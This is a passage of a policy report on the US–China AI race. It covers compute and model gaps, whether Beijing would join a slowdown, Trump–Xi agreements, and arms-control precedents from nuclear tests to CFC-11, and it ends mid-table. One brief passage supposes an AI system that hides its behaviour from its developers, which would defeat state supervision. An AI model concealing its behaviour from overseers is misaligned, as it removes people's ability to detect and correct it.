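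Domestic production is the weakest part of China's position. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 4% as much compute as Nvidia this year. Because Nvidia sells to the whole world, this ratio overstates the gap between the two countries' stocks of compute. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and will get nine times as much computation from each gigabyte. That would leave Huawei with about 1% of Nvidia's output, even after a large increase in Chinese memory production. Imports could change China's position much faster. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make itself until 2028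 or 2029.

### How a small model gap can coexist with a large compute gap

China is roughly 20 months behind in compute and a few months behind in models. Training one good model takes a small part of a country's chips. Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents, running at half their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, could perform 10^26 operations in about four weeks. They could perform the 4 × 10^24 operations needed to train DeepSeek-R1 in about 28 hours. Real training runs are less efficient, but a country with a tenth of the world's compute has plenty for several large runs.

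The American total is also spread over many uses. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, and the rest is divided among rival companies that repeat much of each other's work. This is only a partial explanation, because the best-supplied American company still has far more compute than any Chinese one. Epoch estimates that OpenAI alone has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, close to the roughly two million that its smuggling estimate implies for all of China through 2025.

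Chinese companies save mostly on the experiments needed to find out what works. A leader uses much of its compute on such experiments, many of which fail. A follower can read the published results, hire people who know the methods, or train on a stronger model's outputs, which researchers call distillation. Chip rules put the follower at a disadvantage by keeping it short of compute, and nobody has cleanly separated the effect of these rules from the benefit of following.

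The compute gap is clearer outside benchmarks. An American developer can run more experiments at once and serve more customers, and Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Parrack argues that compute is the real American edge, because as AI takes over research and other work, more chips will mean more researchers and workers. Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies could not. If Parrack is right, a three-month gap in models understates the American position. The model gap and the compute gap should still be reported separately, because a government needs to know both how good its rival's best model is and how many copies the rival can run.

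### The lead in December 2026

All the model measurements so far cover models that outsiders can test, but the lead also includes models that companies have not released. The true lead is the public lead plus the time American companies typically have a model before releasing it, minus the same delay for Chinese companies. If the public lead is three months, the American delay four months and the Chinese delay one month, the true lead is six months. Companies rarely disclose these delays. Washington's interventions over the summer lengthened the American delay, but Chinese models have to pass government safety and content reviews before release, which lengthens the Chinese delay, and Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro to users 12 days before publishing its weights. Unreleased models probably add to the American lead, because American developers have more compute to build them and use them privately,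 though the evidence for that is indirect.

The American lead in general capability is probably three to eight months, with five the best single guess. The lower end is what Raschka's comparison gives for released models. The upper end allows about four months for tuning to public tests, or for American companies holding better models in private, and it matches what CAISI found in April. There is perhaps an 80% chance that the true figure lies in this range, though that is a judgement and not a statistical interval. A lead above eight months is more likely than one below three. The estimate could go out of date quickly. A strong release from Alibaba or DeepSeek could cut the lead by a month or two. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that tighter American rules could stretch it to as much as nine months.

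## Whether Beijing would match a slowdown

The United States leads by three to eight months, so it could not slow down alone for long, and much depends on whether China would slow down too. Washington has never publicly offered Beijing a limit on the pace of AI development, so Beijing has never had to accept or refuse one. Any guess about its answer has to rest on what Chinese officials say, what they sign and enforce, and what they would gain. Statements deserve the least weight, because China gives up nothing by calling for cooperation when the other government is likely to decline, but would have to give something up to enforce a rule that stopped a Chinese company from training a model.

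### What Chinese officials have said

The Chinese statement that opponents of a slowdown can most easily quote gives them less support than it seems to. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports that on 14 September, two days after the heads of American AI companies called for pacing AI development, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. ChinaTechNews cited the remark as evidence that Xi Jinping had rejected a slowdown.

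The Chinese wording is less definite. In Xinhua's Chinese-language report, *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (Cao and Wu, 2026), Guo objects to people who spread "threat narratives" (威胁叙事). According to *中国外交部：散播各种威胁叙事只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026), from the Russian agency Sputnik, a reporter had asked him about the call to slow frontier development and about a claim that Chinese strength in AI could endanger American national security. Guo may have been answering mainly the second part. He did not mention pace, but he said that all parties should promote the "open and inclusive development" of AI.

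Chinese officials nearly always pair governance with development. After the May summit, Guo said that the two countries should promote AI's development and improve its governance (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). A month later, a security centre at Tsinghua University, which has held unofficial talks on AI with Brookings since 2019, repeated his sentence almost word for word in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The People's Daily used the same formula when it called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation (Tian, *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*, 2026). The ministry, the university and the Party newspaper are repeating one position, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. The formula doesn't rule out slower development of frontier AI, but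 it would be an odd choice for a government preparing its public for a slowdown.

In November, Xi also spoke about both AI's spread and its risks. On the 18th he told business leaders in Shenzhen that large AI models had "emerged in large numbers" and reached millions of households (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). The next day he told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Supporters of a slowdown share that worry, but Xi didn't say how to keep AI under control. A government can try to do so through testing, shutdown powers or Party supervision while its companies develop new models as fast as they can.

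### What the Trump–Xi meetings produced

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November, and AI came up each time.

| Meeting | Result on AI | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 13–15 May | Agreement to hold a dialogue between the two governments | Its subjects and participants |
| Washington, 23–25 September | A formal dialogue, with another round due in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Which incidents count, and what each side must report |
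| Shenzhen, 19 November | By Scott Bessent's account, agreement that humans must be involved in major military actions | How it would work; Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention it |

The September agreement is the firmest of the three, because both governments published it in nearly the same words. In the two texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the governments promise an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained how serious an incident must be before a government uses the channel. Such a channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an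 attack, but it would work equally well if both countries were racing at full speed.

The reported November agreement rests on Bessent's account alone. He told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should have no autonomy over major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). On 28 November, Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Neither government appears to have published an account of a separate November round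 of the dialogue.

If Bessent is right, the understanding goes further than some experts thought possible. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, would decide on any use of nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council. Before the May summit, he argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that nuclear weapons were probably "a class of one" and that neither country would willingly give up the advantages of AI in any other military field. An agreement on all major military actions would count against that prediction. But it would govern only how armies use AI, so both countries could keep to it while their developers trained ever stronger models.

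### Washington's refusal

Trump, not Xi, rejected international rules at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, saying the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presents his warning that regulation could hamper innovation as the main contrast with Xi. In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the summit, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

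If somebody proposed an international slowdown this month, the United States could well be the state that stayed out. The claim that China would not stop would then be a poor explanation of why the proposal failed.

None of this means China is willing to slow down. Xi could call for coordination knowing that Trump would decline, and gain diplomatic credit without restraining any Chinese companies. Only a serious American offer would show whether China's position is sincere.

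### What China has built and what it regulates

China's largest institutional initiative is the World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in July 2026. China had proposed it a year earlier at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where delegates also adopted an action plan for global AI governance, according to the Chinese government's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on July 29, 2025* (2025). At this year's conference, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards. The organization gives Beijing a forum it created, which could one day host negotiations about the pace of AI development. But its most likely supporters are developing countries, most of which want more access to AI and would gain little from limiting it.

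China's domestic AI rules, which people sometimes cite as a sign that Beijing already accepts restraint, mostly restrict the release of models. They are stricter than American federal law, but a Chinese developer can comply with all of them and still train as large a model as its chips allow. Under the interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. The measures exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in China. Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated content. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January, provides for closer monitoring of AI risks and, in the same article, state support for AI research and computing infrastructure.

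So the Cooperation Organization, the dialogue, the incident channel, the military understanding and the domestic rules do not commit anyone to slow down.

The rules do show that Beijing has the power to impose a slowdown if it wants one. In November 2020, regulators stopped what would have been the world's largest share listing, by the payments company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. They went on to restrain much of the country's internet industry. The government accepted a large economic loss to keep powerful companies under control. No American regulator has done anything comparable to the AI companies.

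Beijing would find it easier to order a slowdown than to get it carried out everywhere. Local officials gain from growth and prestige, and a successful AI company brings both. During the national campaign against air pollution, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and switched off monitors until Beijing sent its own inspectors. A foreign government that relied on a Chinese promise to slow down would need to know which part of the Chinese state was enforcing it.

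### How Chinese researchers and companies see it

Much Chinese commentary treats a slowdown as a way to preserve the American lead. ChinaTechNews reports that many people connected the September appeals with American limits on chip exports. Because Dario Amodei wants to keep those limits and the American lead, his plan looks from Beijing like a request that China stay second. Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, called Amodei's essay "an attempt to hang on to a vanishing market lead". Shengyu Liu, an engineer at DeepSeek, compared Anthropic reaching advanced AI first to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Liu wants everybody to have cheap, open frontier models, and wrote, "I do not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do this."

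The heads of two Chinese companies have described ambitions that a slowdown would frustrate. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a July 2024 interview that "the real gap is between originality and imitation", and that China would always be a follower if this did not change. He also said that the shortage of advanced chips troubled his company more than money did. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual conference that human-level AI was only a starting point, and that the final goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself and surpass people in every respect. Several slowdown proposals would ban research into self-improving AI. Both men spoke before the current dispute, so their remarks show what they want to build but not how they would respond to an order from Beijing.

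Some of the strongest supporters of limits on AI are Chinese scientists. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, signed a statement in Beijing with Western colleagues. It said that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", which is close to the limit on automated AI research in the California bill and in Plan A. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai warns that "no country can remain immune" to AI's risks and calls them a shared issue that "may transcend bilateral geopolitical interests". At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, joined American developers in promising not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a set threshold. The promise was voluntary, however, and each company chose its own threshold.

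Outsiders cannot easily judge how much influence the scientists have. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA told the same publication that safety discussions within China's AI industry are "very sophisticated" and cover loss of control. He said the wider public hardly discusses existential threats and is very positive about AI. Chinese leaders would therefore face little popular demand for a slowdown, though they would also meet little organised opposition if they decided on one.

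### Whether China still expects to catch up

McGuire makes the best argument that China would refuse. He thinks Beijing's priority is to avoid falling further behind, and that it treats safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and he expects Beijing to see any limit on AI the same way. He concludes that a good agreement is not possible as long as China thinks it can catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, similarly told ChinaTechNews that Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the balance of technological power, and that China "does not need U.S. permission to accelerate or decelerate its AI investments".

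People who think China might agree to a slowdown start from the same premise. They argue that a follower that can't pass the leader gains when both stop, because it gives up only a race it would have lost. China may be in that position because it is short of compute.

A rough calculation shows how much turns on the forecast. Score winning the race as 1 and losing it as 0. Let p be the chance that China wins, d the chance that the race ends in a disaster that leaves the winner no better off than the loser, and s the value of a joint slowdown to China. China should prefer the slowdown when:

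s > p × (1 − d)

Suppose s is 0.5 and d is 0.2. If Chinese leaders give themselves a 30% chance of winning, racing is worth 0.24 to them and they should accept the slowdown. At 70%, racing is worth 0.56 and they should refuse. The same inequality applies to the United States with its own chance of winning, so the government that is more confident of winning is harder to persuade. If each gave itself a 70% chance, both would refuse. This could easily happen, since the Chinese can point to the small gap in models and the Americans to the large gap in compute.

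McGuire proposes making China pessimistic by closing the loopholes in export controls and stretching the American lead from the eight months he assumed to 18 or 24. He expects that Beijing would then accept limits on itself in exchange for even modest limits on American AI. In the calculation, this lowers p. But tighter controls also lower s, because a slowdown under a chip embargo would hold China in second place for as long as both lasted. A longer lead would also make Washington less interested in a deal. If Americans put their chance of winning at 90%, racing would be worth 0.72 to them, and they would turn the deal down.

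The terms of a slowdown matter as much as the odds that Beijing would match it. A common speed limit on AI development would roughly preserve the present order, which China's commentators object to. Beijing should much prefer a common cap on capability, which would let Chinese companies catch up. It might also like a long pause, which would give Huawei time to improve its chips. American opponents of a slowdown can fairly reply that the terms China is most likely to accept would eliminate most of the United States' lead.

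### Whether shared danger and the Party's interest in control would change its mind

The other argument for agreement is that an uncontrolled AI system would threaten the Communist Party as much as anyone. The Party does not tolerate rival centres of power. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that AI directly threatened the Party's control and argued that the government should supervise it more closely. China's leaders would have a strong reason to slow down if they came to believe they might be unable to control frontier AI.

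So far China's leaders have treated the danger of losing control of AI as a matter for supervision. Chen asked for oversight, and the Party can already order companies to censor outputs, register models and report to officials without slowing development. An authoritarian government might even feel safer than a democratic one moving fast, because it thinks it could shut a project down overnight. That confidence would be misplaced if a system could hide its behaviour from its developers, and Chinese safety researchers know this. But leaders who fear losing control have reason to slow down only if they doubt that supervision will work.

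McGuire accepts that both countries want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. He doubts that this is enough, partly because China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which persuaded American and Soviet leaders that they shared a danger. An AI accident could have that effect, though nobody can plan on one that is frightening enough to change minds and small enough to survive. After such an accident, d in the calculation would jump, and racing would look worse to both governments at once.

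The closest thing to a shock so far came on 7 April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls the announcement the turning point in the effort to restart official talks. Anthropic shared the model with selected organisations so that they could repair their systems, but it included no Chinese institution and refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. McGuire says Beijing had long wanted a dialogue, so the announcement probably changed more minds in Washington than in Beijing.

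### What the 2024 talks suggest about Beijing's price

The only earlier official talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, and Americans still argue about them. Washington sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while Beijing sent diplomats, who complained about export controls. McGuire takes this as proof that China uses safety talks to get chips, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) also thinks the Chinese delegation came to get the controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander put more of the blame on a mismatch between the delegations. All three accounts are American, and McGuire worked for the American government that held the talks.

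Even on McGuire's reading, the Geneva talks suggest that Beijing might accept limits in exchange for chips, since it raises chips whenever somebody mentions safety. But Carnegie argues that Washington should reject any such trade, as it did in 2024, and McGuire and the two Brookings writers also want chips kept out of the talks. If the administration agrees with them, it won't offer the one concession that China has named.

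Beijing may be planning for a long contest in which independence in chips matters more than speed. If so, it would lose less from a temporary slowdown. Bessent said in November that Chinese customers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own supply. China makes little compute for itself, so a government that believed the next two years would decide the race should want every H200 it could get. But Bessent has an interest in playing down Chinese demand, and smuggled or rented chips could be filling part of the gap.

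MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that, instead of bargaining, each country restrain itself for its own reasons and the two announce it together. They think the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons worked this way, since neither government made its policy depend on the other's. This approach needs no treaty or concession on chips, and it suits measures that each side would take anyway, such as testing whether models can help with biological weapons. A slowdown would be much harder, because each government's main reason for continuing is that the other might. MacCarthy and Schonander don't propose one, and they want the talks to avoid binding treaties and even shared norms, at least for now.

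### An estimate and the signs that would change it

If the United States made a serious offer, there is perhaps a 25% chance that Beijing would agree within a year to a verified limit on automated AI research that bound both countries equally. The chance might reach 40% if the offer also relaxed chip controls. The chance that Beijing would accept a full halt is closer to 10%, and the chance that it would copy an American slowdown without a deal is about the same. These figures are judgements, and each depends on an American move that the current administration has shown no sign of making. The chances are high enough to justify asking Beijing, but much too low to assume that it would agree.

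Actions that cost China something should move the estimate most. It should rise if:

- China extends its domestic rules to models that companies have not released, or requires approval for large training runs.
- A Chinese official text mentions the pace of development or AI systems that improve themselves, instead of safety in general.
- Beijing lets foreign inspectors into a data centre, or proposes terms on which it would.
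- A Chinese developer pauses training after a serious incident and the government tells Washington through the new channel.

China's choice of delegates will also be informative. Before the dialogue began, there were rumours that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest body. Someone of his rank could make commitments for the government, but a discussion of limits on training would also need engineers from the laboratories. A delegation of only diplomats would suggest a repeat of the Geneva talks.

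The estimate should fall if the dialogue lapses without a further round, if Beijing pools its companies' chips in a single national project, or if it suddenly approves large-scale H200 purchases, which would suggest it had decided that speed mattered. A demand for chips in return for limits would be an encouraging sign, because it would mean Beijing was willing to bargain over pace. The next opportunity to bargain is in mid-December, when Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

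## What earlier agreements between rivals show

The record of earlier restraints between rivals is a rough check on those estimates of how Beijing would respond. It can help show how often the other side also held back, and what the complying side lost when its rival did not.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting nuclear tests, whatever anyone else did. It had just finished a large series, so it gave up little by stopping. The United States kept testing through the summer, but the Soviet move put it under heavy political pressure, as Burr and Montford (2003) describe in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground ones down to five kilotons. On 22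 August, the day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three governments hurried through some last tests and then stopped. The halt lasted almost three years without a treaty or inspectors.

The Soviet Union ended the testing moratorium openly. It announced on 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place ten days after that. He waited until the following spring to test in the atmosphere. By the usual count, the Soviet Union carried out 59 tests in 1961 and the United States ten; in 1962 the United States carried out 96 and the Soviet Union 79. The 1961 Soviet tests included the largest nuclear explosion ever, at about 50 megatons.

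So the United States, which had complied, lost nearly eight months of atmospheric testing, partly by Kennedy's choice. It kept its overall lead, with about nine times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. But Soviet laboratories had prepared a huge series of tests during the moratorium, which did not forbid preparation. A state that intends to leave an AI agreement could likewise stockpile chips and plan training runs while obeying every rule.

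American officials worried more about secret tests. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records a fear in 1961 that Moscow had already resumed testing, though no proof has emerged. The Americans themselves exploited the vague definition of a test. Scientists at Los Alamos secretly ran about 35 experiments with tiny nuclear yields, which the administration chose not to count.

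Inspection was the main obstacle to a permanent test ban. Washington usually demanded 20 inspections a year. Kennedy would eventually have considered five or six, but Moscow never offered more than three. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The American side was also misled by new data suggesting that the Geneva experts had badly underestimated how hard it was to tell a test from an earthquake.

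The three governments settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground testing legal. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere for years. Kennedy had wanted a ban partly to stop China's bomb, and his advisers considered joint military action with Moscow, but Khrushchev showed no interest. The treaty did not stop China, which exploded its first bomb in October 1964.

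### The naval ratio that Japan accepted and then left

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited Britain and the United States to 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, and Japan to 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan had wanted 70% of the American figure, but American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates and knew that Japan would settle for 60%.

Japan had good reasons to accept an inferior position. The navy was taking nearly a third of the national budget, and Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, understood that American shipyards could outbuild Japan's by far more than five to three, so he saw the ratio as a restraint on the United States. Britain and the United States also promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific.

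For more than a decade the parties broadly kept to the battleship limits. They competed in cruisers instead, because the treaty capped the weight of each cruiser at 10,000 tons but not the number of cruisers. Several navies also cheated on weight. In 1936 the Italian cruiser Gorizia, which had been in service for about five years, needed emergency repairs in the British dockyard at Gibraltar, where engineers found that it was well over the limit.

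By then the Japanese officers who resented the ratio had won the argument at home. Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal in December 1934 and in 1937 began building the battleship Yamato, almost twice the old size limit. Yamato entered service in December 1941, seven years after the notice. The United States had not built up to its own limit when Japan decided to leave, so most of its weakness came from low naval spending. It also had time to respond, and in 1940 Congress authorised a 70% expansion of the fleet.

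### The secret Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention is the worst precedent for supporters of a slowdown. Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons in 1969. In 1972 the Soviet Union joined the United States and Britain in sponsoring the convention, which banned developing, producing or stockpiling them. It took effect in 1975 with no provision for inspection. Meanwhile, Soviet leaders were secretly expanding their weapons programme through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

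In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The American government made its suspicions public in 1980 but had no firm proof until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the Soviet biological weapons institutes, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

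The United States fell far behind the Soviet Union in biological weapons, which it had decided it did not need. Its nuclear arsenal still deterred an attack, and the Soviet Union never used what it had built. In a war, falling behind could have been terrible, because Soviet scientists had worked on strains for which Western countries had few defences. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, also point out that a state that complies by giving up a technology learns less about it, while one that cheats keeps learning. This is a serious worry for AI, because a government whose laboratories had stopped might struggle even to recognise what a rival had built.

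### Missile treaties with inspectors

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846. Each country kept inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. Under a later treaty, New START, the two sides carried out 328 inspections between 2011 and 2020. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

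Russia broke the INF Treaty after inspections ended in 2001. American officials date the first flight tests of a banned cruise missile to about 2008. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019. It lost little by complying in the meantime, because it could launch similar missiles from ships and aircraft.

China gained more than Russia did without breaking any rule, because it had never joined the INF Treaty. Over three decades it built a large force of the missiles that the United States and Russia had given up. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific told Congress that about 95% of China's land-based missiles would violate the treaty if China were a party. The United States cited those missiles when it left the treaty. Inspections had protected the two parties against each other for years, but they did not apply to China and could not slow its buildup.

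### Banned CFC-11 from eastern China

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China joined in 1991, after the parties had created a fund to help developing countries pay for the change and given them later deadlines. One of the chemicals is CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, and the parties had to end its production worldwide by 2010.

From about 2013, CFC-11 emissions rose when they should have been falling. Scientists announced the rise in 2018, and *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*, from the American ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA, puts it at more than 13,000 tonnes a year. In 2019 Rigby, Park and colleagues published *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. They combined air measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with wind models, and found that eastern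 China emitted 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, give or take 3,000. That was at least 40 to 60% of the global rise, and most of it came from Shandong and Hebei, the provinces where officials had under-reported air pollution.

The emissions then fell quickly. Eastern China's annual figures, with one standard deviation, were as follows:

- 2008–12: 7,200 ± 1,500 tonnes
- 2014–17: roughly 15,000 tonnes
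- 2019: 5,000 ± 1,000 tonnes

Annual global emissions of CFC-11 fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes. Chinese authorities had found and closed some illegal plants. CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, calls the illegal production the first known substantive violation of the Montreal Protocol, and one of its scientists said the protocol appeared to have passed the test. The violation put other countries at almost no competitive disadvantage. The damage to the ozone layer was small but will continue, because foam in eastern China could hold up to 112,000 extra tonnes of the gas, which will leak out over decades.

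The evidence fits illegal production by companies better than a decision by the central government. Encouragingly, the government acted once outsiders could show where the gas was coming from, but the breach had gone on for about five years before anyone announced it.

### China's own nuclear record

China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 as one of the five recognised nuclear powers, so the treaty put no ceiling on its arsenal. China's main duty was not to help others acquire nuclear weapons, and its early compliance was poor. In the mid-1990s a Chinese company sold Pakistan magnets for enriching uranium, and in 1996 China promised to stop helping nuclear facilities that were not open to international inspection.

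China's conduct on nuclear testing is more informative. The United States and Russia had both stopped testing by October 1992. China carried out seven more tests, the last in July 1996, and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September. By then it had tested 45 times in all, and the United States more than 1,000 times. China accepted a rule that preserved a large American advantage in test data, but only once it had finished the tests it wanted. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, and it has never entered into force.

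In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under-secretary of state, told a conference in Geneva that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations under the test ban. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese institute JIIA, reports that DiNanno alleged China had used decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large cavity to muffle the shock.

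The CTBTO (2026), which monitors the test ban, confirmed that it had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart that day. Its network can identify nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller. A Chinese ambassador rejected the charge in an interview published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). PISM, a Polish institute, noted in *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) that no other government had confirmed the allegation, but that it fitted what independent experts had already suspected. The public evidence does not settle the matter. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026) reported that in September the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear blasts.

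China has never accepted a numerical limit on its nuclear weapons. At the start of 2025 it had about 600 warheads, compared with about 3,700 in the American military stockpile and 4,300 in the Russian one. It held one round of arms control talks with Washington in November 2023 and then broke them off over American arms sales to Taiwan. On 16 October 2026 Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, said the American demand that China join disarmament talks was unfair and unrealistic.

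A month later Beijing's tone was softer. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but no steps towards limits. Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts first, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump said that Beijing had asked him to give up 2,000 weapons in return for halting its own build-up. Even after such a cut, the United States would have nearly three times as many warheads as China. Washington has also been pushing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026).

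Another promise is unusually relevant because it concerned secret activity on computers. In September 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye found that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the fall had begun a year before the agreement. By late 2018 a senior National Security Agency official was saying that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed.

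### The sceptics' reading and the reply

McGuire says China has a poor record of keeping its arms control commitments. He also reports that Chinese military strategists believe Soviet concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline, which gives Beijing a historical reason to distrust arms control. Dodge and Hochberg argue that China wants AI arms control because American courts would enforce it on American companies, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and with Soviet cheating in the Cold War.

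Limits would be enforced unevenly, because an American company that broke one would have far more to fear from lawsuits, journalists and its own employees than a Chinese company acting with official approval. The claim that China intends to cheat has weaker support. Dodge and Hochberg's evidence about Chinese conduct comes mostly from trade and technology disputes, and their arms control cases are German and Soviet. China has accepted so few limits on its own forces that its record of keeping them is short. The magnets, the hacking agreement and the alleged test are reasons for strict verification, but they can't establish how Beijing would treat a limit it had bargained for.

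China replies that a weaker state has good reason to refuse a limit that would make its weakness permanent. An equal freeze on warheads today would keep the American advantage at about six to one. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) lists China's smaller arsenal as one reason it resists a three-way treaty. The Arms Control Association's *How Can the U.S. Engage China in Arms Control?* (2026) includes a Chinese perspective that Washington has never taken China's concerns seriously. These reasons explain why China refuses limits, but they are no defence against the charge that it breaks the limits it accepts.

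Japan signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922 and China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, although the terms left each behind its rivals. Japan expected to fall further behind without a treaty, and China had finished its own nuclear tests. Neither condition clearly holds for AI, because China still hopes to catch up and its companies are still developing their models.

McGuire's other historical claim, that American–Soviet nuclear negotiations achieved nothing of substance before the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, is too strong. The two governments had already observed a test moratorium and signed the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which banned nuclear explosions on the continent and let each party inspect the others' bases. The crisis did make a difference, since the test ban treaty followed nine months later, but the earlier steps show that the two governments could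 manage some restraint without a near-disaster.

### How closely each case resembles AI

| Case | Could outsiders see the activity? | Who had to comply | Commercial value | Could a short breach be decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Large blasts, yes; small underground ones, often not | Three states | Very little | No |
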